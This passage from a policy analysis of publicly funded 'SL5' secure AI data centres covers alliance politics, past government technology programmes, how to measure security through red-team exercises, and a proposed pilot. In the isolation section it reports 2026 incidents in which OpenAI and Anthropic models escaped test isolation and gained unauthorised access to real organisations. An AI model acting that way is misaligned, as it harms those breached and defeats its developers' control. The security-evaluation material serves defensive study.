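Poor security wouldn't reassure a rival either. An unguarded lead is easy to steal or sabotage, and good defences make an attack less worthwhile. How a country builds the tier probably also affects the rival's reaction. A company protecting a commercial product looks less threatening than a secret Defense Department project to build AGI. In principle, attestation could let an inspector confirm which software and weights a machine is running without seeing the weights. Current hardware isn't good enough for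 that, and both governments would have to trust the chip maker. None of this protects a half-built site, so the construction years remain the dangerous period.

Allies have a more concrete grievance. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski write that companies and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and that their contracts gave them no remedy.

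Most allies can't escape this dependence by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier systems, and that the cost of keeping up with the best models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 every year. An air-gapped American programme could make the dependence worse, because if the best model never leaves the enclave, even an ally with guaranteed access to the commercial service gets only the second best.

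However, Washington cut off its allies by applying export controls to an ordinary online service, so those allies would be exposed even if nobody built SL5. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, learn to run models on their own hardware, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a backup. They warn that the backup is politically risky, since Chinese companies now lead in open-weight models and relying on them would be awkward for an American ally.

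A state that builds SL5 could offer its allies two kinds of access. It could let their staff send questions to the model inside the enclave, which protects the weights but lets the host cut off access. Or it could place a copy in an allied country, which removes that power but creates another site that has to withstand the most capable attackers. Sending questions is the safer choice while few sites can meet the standard, provided that a treaty sets a notice period and says when the host may cut the connection, although the host would still be physically able to break those terms.

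### Objections to the tier and objections to the state

Some objections to the highest tier would apply even if a company built all of it with its own money and let no agency inside. The company's lead might still be too short to justify the cost, and its researchers would still be working in an awkward building. The company would do better to guard fewer models for less time, invest in tools that make isolated research faster, and accept a lower level of security for models that rivals will soon match.

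Building the highest tier without the state would remove most of the worries about agency control. Export controls would remain, but no official could close the data centre by withdrawing a clearance. In a joint programme, these worries call for legal rather than technical remedies: limits on what agencies may demand in return for support, public reporting, and a vetting process that foreign researchers can pass.

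The international objection is partly to the state's involvement and partly to the highest tier itself. Rivals would distrust any sealed facility that might hold a decisive technology, though military ownership would make the distrust worse. Allies depend on American export law whoever pays for the facility. Someone who worries only about agency control can still support grants and published designs while opposing government-owned sites. But anyone who thinks that the lead is too short, and that cheaper defences should be used against sabotage, should oppose spending on the full tier, whether the money is public or private.

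## What earlier joint programmes achieved

The United States has tried most forms of co-investment on other technologies. A chip consortium split its costs with the government, two defence programmes paid commercial manufacturers for secure chips, and a research agency funded provably correct software for aircraft. Contractors have run government-owned weapons laboratories since the Second World War. Of these, only the aircraft software programme published tests in which professional attackers tried to break in before and after the work.

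### SEMATECH

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest producer of semiconductors, and US officials worried that American weapons would come to depend on foreign chips. Fourteen American chip makers formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on manufacturing methods, in 1987 and 1988. The Defense Department paid half of its budget, $100 million a year, and the members paid the rest.

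The consortium was a not-for-profit corporation that its members controlled. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review by Congress's auditors, credits much of the consortium's success to this arrangement, because the companies knew their own weaknesses and had money at stake. Equipment makers could sell what they developed with SEMATECH's help. At first, members had the exclusive right to buy it for a year, but from 1991 they had only the right to receive it first.

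SEMATECH aimed for world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected it to match Japan in equipment by then, but expected Japanese factories to still make chips more cheaply because fewer of their chips were defective.

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget internally, building and using its own demonstration factory. In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a level that threatened those suppliers' survival. The consortium moved money to the suppliers, and by 1992 it was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity. AI developers could repeat SEMATECH's original mistake by building a demonstration SL5 site without bringing the chip makers, who control many of the missing security features, into the programme.

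Smaller companies gained little. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers that had not joined the programme and found that their companies had generally received slight benefits at most. Most of the executives said they couldn't afford the minimum dues of $1 million a year. The government had also never decided what would justify ending its funding.

It is hard to tell whether the public money added anything. Another report in GAO's *Federal Research* series notes that at least two members had charged part of their contributions to government contracts as overhead. If a company recovers $2 million of a $10 million contribution that way, and the government matches the full $10 million, taxpayers pay $12 million of the $20 million total, or 60%.

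In *High Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), Irwin and Klenow compared the research spending of SEMATECH members with that of other American chip makers. They found that members reduced their spending relative to non-members, which they took as a sign that SEMATECH mostly saved companies from duplicating each other's work. In their view, companies have good reason to pool such work without a subsidy.

But lower spending doesn't necessarily mean less useful research. Suppose five AI developers would each spend $20 million on the same method of screening training data for poisoning. If they instead share a $40 million project, with the government paying half, total spending falls from $100 million to $40 million. The grant looks harmful if judged by spending alone, yet each developer gets the results of a project twice as large as the one it would have run itself.

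Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, describe the fall in research spending that Irwin and Klenow found as small and only marginally significant, and dispute how it was interpreted. In economic models, companies that agree on joint research may spend more or less than before, depending on how easily discoveries leak to rivals, so a fall in spending doesn't show why they cooperated. Flamm and Wang found only three studies of SEMATECH that could be called rigorous. The consortium's own claim, in *SEMATECH 1987-1997*, that the experiment led the country to pre-eminence in chips therefore goes well beyond the evidence.

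Federal funding ended in 1996 by mutual agreement, and the members then paid more than they had before, so they evidently valued the work. This supports using a temporary subsidy to start cooperation, although the members may have been willing to pay for the work all along.

### Trusted Foundry

A chip factory could secretly alter a military design or leak it. The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025) describes how the Defense Department and the NSA set up the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 to get chips from vetted manufacturers. The department signed a ten-year contract making IBM its sole provider of secure manufacturing. The contract was a purchase rather than a matched investment, and IBM kept the factories.

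The department had accredited 64 other suppliers by 2014, but according to Federal News Network only IBM could meet its needs. In October 2014 IBM announced it was transferring its chip-making business to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned company based in the United States. GAO concluded that the department faced difficult and possibly expensive decisions because it had relied on one supplier and had not looked for alternatives when its own advisers first called the matter urgent. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a speaker complained that the department had taken six years, until 2009, to produce a strategy, and had done so only after Congress legislated.

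The new supplier, GlobalFoundries, soon fell behind too when it stopped developing its next generation of chips in August 2018. That October, *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, 2018) warned that the department was at very high risk of losing this supplier as well and had no plan for the loss.

The underlying problem was that the military bought too few chips. A state-of-the-art factory is too expensive for the Defense Department to maintain for its small orders of many different chips (National Academies, 2024). Leading chip makers don't seek its business and sometimes avoid it. The government has nevertheless kept paying for the older arrangement. *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* (I-Connect007) reports on the third consecutive ten-year contract. IBM no longer owns the factories, but *IBM Secures $576M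 DMEA Contract for Semiconductor Supply Chain Support* (Cooper, 2024) describes a deal under which it will help secure military production at commercial sites in Vermont, New York and Canada.

It is uncertain how much these efforts improved security. Accreditation confirms that a factory follows certain rules, but doesn't measure how many altered chips those rules have stopped. The protection also covers only one stage of a chip's life. Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) quotes Victoria Coleman, who contrasts Trusted Foundry's exclusive focus on fabrication with a newer approach that covers the whole life cycle. The article also describes a review panel that considered access to commercial chips essential.

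### Secure Enclave

The Secure Enclave programme tried to avoid this lag by paying a leading commercial manufacturer to make advanced chips for the government. Intel (2024) announced in September 2024 that it would receive up to $3 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. According to Manufacturing Dive, the money was also meant to help Intel prepare 18A, its most advanced manufacturing process, for commercial customers. If that worked, commercial sales would help keep the military's supplier up to date.

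The money came at the expense of other research. Fortune (2024) reported that the Commerce Department took it from its grant programme after agencies disagreed over who should pay. Fortune also reported that Commerce then scrapped a planned programme for commercial research and had to reject an application from the equipment maker Applied Materials for a $4 billion project in Silicon Valley. Some of the $3 billion may therefore have displaced private investment elsewhere.

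By the time Intel signed, it had one deal worth up to $7.86 billion for its commercial factories and another worth $3 billion for Secure Enclave, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel and U.S. ink funding contract*. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government would take a stake of about 10% in the company for $8.9 billion, including $3.2 billion of Secure Enclave money. Intel said it would still meet its obligations under the programme, but it is unclear how much secure capacity it has built since then.

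The government is now both a customer and a part-owner of its supplier, which makes it harder to drop the supplier if the chips are late. Companies also face the risk that the government will change its mind. GAO reported in 2026 that Commerce had cancelled the award for a national semiconductor research centre and cancelled or paused awards for advanced chip packaging.

### HACMS

DARPA ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) from 2012 to 2017. Its contractors rebuilt the software of several vehicles using formal methods, which include computer-checked mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. Such proofs can rule out classes of error, including the memory errors that often let attackers run their own code.

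*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) explains that researchers first tried their methods on vehicles open to everyone in the programme and then applied them to restricted ones. The open aircraft was a small quadcopter, and the restricted one was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A separate contractor, Draper Laboratory, led the red team.

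The red team received all the source code and design documents, and each of the main tests lasted six weeks. The table combines accounts from the programme's managers, the software's builders and the red team.

| Stage | Attackers' access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Vehicles, documents and source code | Took control of the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
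| End of phase 1 | The same information, with remote attacks only | Failed to break into the quadcopter |
| End of phase 2 | Also full administrator rights over the camera software's part of the mission computer | Destroyed the quadcopter's camera software but couldn't disrupt flight or escape to other parts |
| Final flight demonstrations | An infected USB device and malicious camera software on the helicopter | The helicopter stayed safe |
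| Final assessment | The finished vehicles | Found no memory errors or failures of isolation in the verified components, but found other vulnerabilities |

The phase 2 result depended on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system, and seL4 has a proof that it keeps programs apart. The contractors left the camera software unverified and ran it in its own compartment. The attackers could do anything inside that compartment, a much harder test than attacking from outside.

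The published accounts differ in emphasis. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, who built the aircraft software, write that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the parts they had re-engineered. Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017) praises an "unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack but lists three kinds of remaining weakness:

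- Some specifications were wrong. An aircraft could leave its permitted area, and a ground vehicle could crash into obstacles because the model of its braking was poor.
- Communications were still vulnerable, since the programme had excluded much of communications security early on.
- Non-expert users could misunderstand what a tool guaranteed and build something insecure.

These findings are compatible, because a proof shows that software meets its specification but offers no protection if the specification is wrong. Even in the successful helicopter demonstration, the attack compromised some subsystems, though it did not affect safe operation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019).

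The tests also left out much of what an SL5 attacker would try. The red team couldn't physically attack the vehicles, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer and colleagues treated every command from an authorised user as legitimate, and they saw no straightforward remedy if an attacker stole that user's identity. The final demonstrations did include a malicious maintenance worker, but a spy with valid access to model weights poses a different problem. Six weeks of testing is also very short compared with an operation that lasts years and employs a thousand experts.

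Of the five cases, HACMS is still the best evidence that public money can buy measurable security. DARPA funded both the builders and the attackers, which calls for some caution, but the red team published flaws that embarrassed the programme. Cofer and colleagues released their tools and models as open source, and Boeing's own engineers modified the helicopter, so the methods didn't depend entirely on the researchers who invented them.

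The work is labour-intensive, however. Fisher and colleagues report that seL4 took two person-years to design and write, and another 11 to prove correct. Adoption has also been slow. DARPA says the tools have spread to parts of the government and industry, but 13 years after the programme began, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Air Force Reaper Drones to Test New Anti-Hacking Software* still described a military trial as upcoming.

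### The national laboratories

The US Energy Department owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run 16 of them. The government pays for the buildings, equipment and research. The contractor, which may be a university, company or partnership, employs the staff and earns a fee. Nevo's full-scale SL5 facilities would work in much the same way.

This model has produced exceptional science under tight restrictions, including the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, but it has not reliably kept secrets. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist whom the British had cleared, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb he was helping to build there. In 1999 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed a long series of security problems and concluded that the Energy Department was incapable of reforming itself. Congress responded by creating the National Nuclear Security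 Administration to run the weapons laboratories. Yet in 2006 police on a drug investigation found classified Los Alamos documents in the home of a former contract worker.

These incidents don't give a failure rate, since nobody outside government knows how many thefts the laboratories prevented or never noticed. But Fuchs and the contract worker already had access, so better walls would not have stopped them. For an SL5 site, this makes staff vetting, the two-person rule and limits on portable storage at least as important as shielding.

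The U.S. national laboratories are now working with AI companies. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million to develop scientific AI models with industry, and that Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos keeps up with commercial AI by using a company's model instead of training a competing one.

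CSIS also warns of new risks. Classified weapons systems are on closed networks, but AI work is often done in less restricted areas, and every partner with access to shared data gives attackers another way in. If a foreign intelligence service broke in to steal a commercial model, American officials might mistake the intrusion for an attempt to spy on nuclear weapons and respond much more severely. The same could happen if Nevo's SL5 facilities were built at weapons laboratories.

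### How the five cases compare

| Programme | Did public money add to private spending? | Did security improve by an independent measure? | Did the product stay close to the commercial frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Disputed; members' research spending fell relative to non-members | Not a security programme | Yes; about level with Japan in equipment by 1992 |
| Trusted Foundry | No clear evidence; the government bought a service | Accreditation, but no known measure of attacks prevented | No; its main supplier stopped developing newer generations |
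| Secure Enclave | Unclear; it also displaced another research programme | No known public result | Too early to tell; depends on Intel |
| HACMS | No clear evidence; DARPA funded the research | Yes, against the attacks the red team was allowed to try | Flight performance held up, but adoption was slow |
| National laboratories | Little to add to; the government pays for most of the work | No overall measure; outside reviewers found repeated failures | In AI, by running commercial models |

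No programme in the table shows both that a subsidy made companies spend more on security and that the extra spending worked. Private spending has been studied best in a case that wasn't about security, and there is little information on it from the case with the best evidence of security.

### Where AI data centres differ

AI data centres are a much larger undertaking than SEMATECH was. Even if SEMATECH's annual budget of $200 million were tripled to allow for inflation, it would be less than 0.1% of the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026. A contribution of that size could pay for shared research but would hardly affect what the industry builds.

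Code size also limits the lessons that can be drawn from HACMS. At seL4's rate of 11 person-years per 10,000 lines, proving a million lines of code correct would take 1,100 person-years. AI tools that write proofs may have reduced this effort considerably. Fisher and colleagues recommend verifying only the parts that the rest of the system depends on. In an SL5 enclave, those might be the device that limits outbound traffic and the firmware that prevents the host from accessing an accelerator's memory. The code for both could stay fairly small however large the data centre became.

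These programmes also ran longer than AI hardware stays in use. HACMS lasted almost five years, while an AI accelerator has a useful life of roughly four, and a ten-year contract like Trusted Foundry's would outlast two generations of chips.

A commercial AI model may also serve millions of people over the internet, while a drone takes orders from a few authorised operators and a weapons laboratory admits vetted staff. Even in an SL5 network without those customers, researchers would be changing code and running experiments every day, whereas the HACMS red team attacked software with a fixed job.

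AI developers can have a stronger incentive to keep secure facilities up to date than the Pentagon's chip suppliers had. The Pentagon was a minor customer and its suppliers earned most of their money elsewhere, so they had little reason to modernise its secure production. A developer that moves its best model into an SL5 enclave depends on the enclave for its own research and will want the newest chips there. That incentive is much weaker if a government-owned site holds only a copy of the model and the company does its main work elsewhere.

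## What a programme would have to show about effectiveness

A programme for SL5 could collect from the start the evidence that the earlier programmes lack, but it can't do so by counting thefts.

### Why a clean record proves little

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may never learn that someone else has its weights. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reports that Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected inside critical American networks for months or years, and that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems. Most AI companies also don't have to report incidents. OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no connection to a foreign government.

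The number of known incidents can rise as security improves. Suppose a group of sites suffers ten intrusions a year and discovers two of them. A programme cuts the intrusions to five and improves monitoring, so that the sites discover four. The number of known intrusions has doubled, although the actual number has halved. A year with no known incidents may also mean only that nobody tried, since RAND expects states to run SL5-type operations rarely.

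The most capable attackers keep their methods secret. A state that uses an unknown software flaw risks revealing it to the vendor, who can then fix it, so the state has good reason to save its best tools for the targets it wants most. People who write security standards or test defences therefore have to guess what those tools are.

A list of controls doesn't measure how well a data centre resists attack. Two data centres can have the same locks, encryption and shielding, and one can still be breached in an afternoon because a technician left a maintenance connection open. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that unless audits test real security outcomes, companies will optimise for the audit. They call for studies of whether different assessors reach the same result, and whether organisations that score well have fewer security incidents.

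A programme would have to support four claims, and evidence for one of them does little to support the others.

| Claim | Suitable measure | A result that would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The controls are in place | Independent attestation and inspection | Every machine runs the approved software, but the software has a flaw |
| They resist realistic attack | The attacker's cost and the time to detection | The red team fails because it had two weeks and no inside help |
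| They keep working as the system changes | Repeated tests after changes | The site passes its annual test and replaces the software a week later |
| Public money caused the improvement | Comparison with unfunded sites | Funded sites improve, but so do all the others |

### Checking that the controls are in place

When an accelerator with attestation starts up, its hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that loads and signs the result with a protected key. A separate system compares the fingerprint with a list of approved versions. The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry body, told the UK government that a model's owner can keep the key that decrypts the weights and release it only if everything matches, so a machine with altered software never gets weights it can read. The consortium contrasts this with contracts and cloud providers' certifications,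 which don't prove what a machine is running.

A programme could publish two figures from such a system: the share of machines that matched the approved list all month and the number of mismatches nobody could explain.

Attestation covers chips but not physical access to them. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes linking attestation to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and letting third parties check the combined evidence. An outside inspector could then match every replaced component to a logged visit and a recording.

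The isolation failures of 2026 are good evidence that isolation needs to be checked. In July, OpenAI models reached Hugging Face's systems. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a threat-hunting manager at the security company Forescout, describes three other incidents in which Anthropic's models reached the public internet during cybersecurity tests and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. In some of the year's incidents, models escaped isolation by exploiting vulnerabilities. In others, configuration errors had left a route to the internet open, although the models' instructions described a simulation.

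The incidents show that two leading developers were wrong about isolation they relied on for risky work. Because they happened in test environments, they don't show how secure an SL5 enclave would be. A simple automated check, in which a machine inside the boundary regularly tries to reach the outside, should catch a route left open by mistake. It would miss flaws that nobody knows about, which take an actual attack to find.

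### Measuring resistance to attack

Whether a red team got in is a crude measure of security. Testers with ordinary tools might breach one site in 20 working days, while breaching another might take 2,000 working days, an employee's password and an undisclosed software flaw. Both sites failed, but the second is far harder to steal from. Testers should therefore record the working days, money and special access that each attack needed.

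The other useful figure is how long defenders take to detect a leak, compared with how long the thief needs to copy the weights. The detection target has to be based on the bandwidth cap, because the share of the weights stolen is the outbound rate multiplied by the time until the leak is stopped, divided by the file size. If a one-terabyte model leaks at 10 kilobytes a second and the defenders stop it after 90 days, the thief has about 8% of the file. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief has the whole file in 12 days, so detection after 90 days is too late to prevent the theft.

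Testers can also time how quickly guards respond to alarms. The draft SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, uses the intelligence agencies' response times of five minutes where protected material is left unlocked and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers.

Making the attack realistic is much harder. Gekker and colleagues think commercial red teams can imitate criminals and some leading cyber institutions, but that no commercial service can fully simulate a top-priority state operation. They would compensate by giving testers things a state might obtain for itself, including insider credentials, physical access, full knowledge of the system and the network access that an undisclosed flaw would provide. The testers would then skip years of preparation and start as if it had succeeded, much as the HACMS red team started phase 2 with full control of one compartment.

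The paper also recommends that written specifications state the person-years, budget and permitted tactics of a test. Otherwise a company could hire a small team, forbid its most effective methods and still claim to have passed. Gekker and two other authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming to AI developers, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from these recommendations. Their admission that no commercial service is good enough for SL5 is more credible because it goes against Irregular's interest.

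### What a run of failed attacks proves

Under Nevo's plan for IFP, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead quarterly "live-fire" exercises. The teams would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, social engineering and insider credentials, and companies would have to fix critical problems quickly. If the teams failed every time, it would still be unclear how much that should reassure anyone.

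Assume that a red team makes n independent attempts to steal the weights, and that each has the same chance p of success. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For four attempts, 0.05^(1/4) is about 0.47, so the bound is 53%. A site that loses its weights in half of all attempts still has a 6% chance of surviving four in a row.

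| Failed attempts in a row | Time needed at four a year | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 year | 53% |
| 8 | 2 years | 31% |
| 12 | 3 years | 22% |
| 29 | Just over 7 years | Just under 10% |
| 59 | Nearly 15 years | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Nearly 75 years | Just under 1% |

Over the two to three years of Nevo's sprint, a perfect record would leave the bound between 31% and 22%.

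In the earlier worked example, a security programme cut the chance of theft from 20% to 5%. If those were success rates per attempt, an unimproved site would stop the attackers in all four of four exercises 41% of the time, and an improved site 81% of the time. Four exercises without a successful theft would therefore only double the odds that the programme had worked. Twelve would raise those odds about eightfold, which is respectable evidence but takes three years to collect.

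Even these bounds are optimistic, for several reasons.

- Real attackers may be better than the red team. If a state would succeed twice as often, the bound on its success rate is 44% after 12 exercises. After four it is above 100%, so the exercises have ruled nothing out. Government teams are stronger than commercial ones, but they may hold back their best tools, because using an undisclosed flaw in a test can reveal it to the company's defenders.
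- The system changes. If a developer replaces its accelerators after the eighth exercise, only the last four tested the present system, and the bound returns to 53%.
- The attempts may not be independent. Twelve exercises by the same people with the same four ideas are worth little more than four.

A state can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 22% chance, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds more than half the time.

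Quarterly exercises are still worth having, because a successful attack is far more informative than a failed one. A single theft shows that a site is not secure and gives engineers something to fix. But fewer, longer exercises may be more realistic, given that CISA spent eight months assessing a single federal agency. The number of exercises should depend on how many good testers are available, and nobody should treat a year without a successful attack as proof that a site is secure.

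Tests of individual parts can give much tighter figures. A machine can try to push data past the bandwidth cap hundreds of times in a day. If the cap holds in all of 299 trials, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate for that kind of attempt is below 1%. They can also test detection by sending dummy files out along different routes. If all of 59 attempts set off an alarm, they can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar attempts would.

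Such results can be multiplied together only if the barriers fail independently. If a thief has to break into the network, reach the enclave and then get the weights out, and each step has at most a 22% chance of success, the overall chance would then be at most about 1%. But Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can modify an accelerator's firmware can disable memory isolation, attestation and encrypted data paths all at once. If there is a 5% chance that a state can exploit a flaw that gets it past every barrier, its overall chance of success is at least 5%, however well the separate tests went.

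### Testing again after changes

A control that worked in January may stop working by March because someone updated a driver. With annual tests, a control that breaks at a random time stays broken for an average of six months before the next test. Quarterly tests cut that to about six weeks, and daily automated checks to half a day. The average time a control stays broken before anyone notices is therefore a good measure of whether protection lasts.

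Automated checks can't replace people who think like attackers. Gekker and colleagues would combine continuous checks with periodic outside audits, and they point to the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. They suggest deadlines for fixing problems that a red team finds, such as two weeks for urgent flaws and four weeks for high-priority ones, with a retest to confirm each fix. They would also decide in advance how to handle weaknesses that testers noticed but couldn't exploit. This is sensible for SL5, because a thousand experts may be able to exploit a weakness that a small team couldn't exploit in a few weeks.

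When firmware changes, testers should try again to cross from the host into the accelerator. Developers who switch to a smaller model should lower the bandwidth cap, because its weights could be stolen in less time. The draft standard also has developers record which version of a detector screened each batch of outside data, so that they can rescreen the data when detection improves significantly.

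A research enclave will be hard to test on this schedule, because no outside team can attack every version if staff and AI systems submit new code every day. A programme can reduce the problem by keeping the safety-critical parts, such as the device that limits outbound traffic, small and rarely changed, and by running full attack exercises only when those parts change.

### Showing that public money made the difference

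A funded site may improve because the whole industry is improving. Suppose a red team needs 100 working days to steal from a typical site. Two years later, it needs 400 days at funded sites and 250 at unfunded ones. The funded sites gained 300 days, but the unfunded sites gained 150 without help, so the programme accounts for about half of the improvement at funded sites.

Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is already working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to production systems. A grant for the same work would seem successful even if it made no difference to what the companies did.

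Comparisons can also mislead if the most careful companies are the first to apply. If six sites want funding, the government could draw lots to decide which three receive it now and which three receive it in two years. There are 20 ways to choose three sites from six, so the three funded sites would be the three that improved most by luck alone one time in 20. With four sites and two grants, the equivalent result would occur by luck one time in six, so it would be weak evidence. There are few frontier developers, so it would probably be better to draw lots among sites, or among separate security measures at one company, than among companies.

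The unfunded sites also have to let a red team attack them, and they have little reason to agree. The government could offer the tests for free, but a free test with a list of flaws is itself public support. One solution is to test those sites only at the start and the end and to report serious flaws immediately, although the comparison will then slightly understate the effect of the grants.

Shared research needs a different method, because a published enclave design can help unfunded sites as much as funded ones. Officials could ask each company for its security plan and budget before the research begins, then check whether it adopted the design earlier than it had planned to adopt anything similar. Companies might submit unambitious plans to make the programme look good, so auditors should compare the plans with past spending.

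### A small secure-inference pilot

*After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for IAPS, recommends that the White House, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CAISI start by working with industry on a small-scale pilot of secure inference, which means running an already trained model securely. The pilot would test whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost, but the memo doesn't set a size, a budget or a threshold for success.

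RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes one possible design, which divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through data diodes (devices that let data travel in only one direction), and uses formal methods for the most critical components. RAND thinks such a centre could be built today with proven technologies. This is compatible with Nevo's doubts about existing sites, because RAND's design gives up a lot of usefulness through limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. Although the components are proven, only attacks on the whole site can show whether they work together.

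One advantage of fixed software is that the red team attacks the same system each quarter, so a year's exercises can count as four attempts on one target.

The government should set the conditions for expanding or stopping a pilot before construction starts. SEMATECH's sponsors never decided what would justify ending their funding, and the agencies and contractors who build a pilot will want to continue it.

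To set the baseline, the developer first runs the same model and workload on ordinary servers, and the same red team attacks them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that a certificate for an ordinary data centre isn't an adequate security baseline, because AI data centres hold an unusual concentration of value and their operators have to expect attacks by capable states and sophisticated insiders. NIST has drafted a security guideline for AI data centres, which could supply a common checklist.

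Security reduces performance and also adds to the bill, so the pilot should combine the two:

cost relative to baseline = (1 + extra cost) ÷ (1 − performance loss)

With 30% extra cost and a 10% performance loss, each unit of useful computing costs 1.44 times the baseline (1.3 ÷ 0.9). With a 25% performance loss, it costs 1.73 times the baseline.

One-off costs will make a small pilot look more expensive per chip than a larger programme would be. If vetting staff and designing the site cost $20 million, that adds $20,000 per chip for 1,000 chips, or 44% of the $45,000 that IFP estimated for a chip in an ordinary data centre. For 100,000 chips, it adds $200 per chip. The operators should therefore report one-off costs separately from those that grow with the number of chips.

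The thresholds below are illustrative, except for the 10% limit on performance loss. Gekker and colleagues set that limit as a target for a more ambitious device, which is described below.

| Decision point | Expand | Fix and test again | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Complete before construction | Some measurements missing | Developer refuses to allow them |
| Performance loss | Under 10% | 10% to 25% | Over 25% after a year of tuning |
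| Cost per unit of useful computing | Under 1.5 times baseline | 1.5 to 2 times | Over 2 times, excluding one-off costs |
| Attack results | No theft in four exercises, and defenders find each intrusion before 10% of the weights could leave | A theft or late detection with a repairable cause | The same kind of flaw returns after two repairs |
| Planned software update | All controls pass again | One fails and engineers can repair it | The site can't be updated without losing protection |

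A site should meet every condition in the "expand" column before the government pays for a larger one. Meeting them would justify the next experiment, perhaps a site that can also fine-tune models, but four clean exercises would be too little evidence to claim that the site had reached SL5.

Like Nevo's prototypes, the pilot would not test secure training. It would also provide little evidence about protecting research techniques, for which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies may need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. A few operators running a finished model can work under those restrictions much more easily than a research department can.

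### Protections that are still research problems

The Confidential Computing Consortium, which exists to promote confidential computing, acknowledges several of the technology's well-known limits. Confidential computing can't fully prevent distillation, and it doesn't stop poisoned data. Secrets may also leak through logs, debugging tools and performance monitoring, because the connections to accelerators may not be fully protected.

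Gekker and colleagues add that even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them can expose the weights. If a system had 40 components and each independently had a 99% chance of having no exploitable flaws, the chance that all 40 had none would be only 67%. Most current work also covers inference rather than training. Egan's *Trusted Hardware for AI Workloads* lists what engineers still need to extend the technology from single processors to clusters of accelerators: efficient attestation and key management, secure links between chips, and protection for the accelerators' memory. Vendors are developing the methods with limited input from outside security researchers.

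Gekker and colleagues propose replacing most of this stack with a secure weight module, a sealed device that stores the weights, does all the computing inside and accepts only a few simple commands. Leading firms estimate that making hardware tamper-resistant against states will take 18 months to four years. If work began in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, so at the slower pace it would miss the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. The complete module is probably several years from production. Even a perfect module wouldn't prevent distillation. Developers might limit distillation by returning less detail, adding noise or watching for suspicious patterns of queries, but each can make the model less useful.

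Side-channel attacks are an open problem for both chip designers and testers. IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them, and independent researchers struggle to check because the designs are secret. The government could help by making access for outside testers a condition of paying for secure chips.

Effectiveness against data poisoning is even harder to show, because reliable detectors don't exist yet and Thiergart and colleagues list how to test or certify one as an open question. A programme can report what share of known attacks a detector catches, but that figure is weak evidence that the detector would catch a method a state has kept secret.

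Some narrower guarantees are more realistic. Gekker and colleagues suggest network equipment that is formally verified to stop a machine or AI agent from sending out more than a set amount of data. A funding agreement could require such a limit, along with a maximum detection time measured by testers. It can't yet require a data centre that will reliably keep out a leading state, because nobody knows how to build one or prove that it would work.

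## Who should write the standard and check compliance

Nobody can prove that a site would keep out a leading state, so someone has to judge how much evidence is enough. In a co-investment programme, that judgement decides whether a company gets its grant or permit, and whether the officials who backed the project can call it a success. The company and the officials both have a stake in the judgement, so they shouldn't be the only ones making it.

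### Four jobs

The work divides into four jobs:

1. writing the requirements and deciding what counts as evidence of meeting them;
2. testing a particular site;
3. accrediting it, which is the formal decision that it meets the standard;
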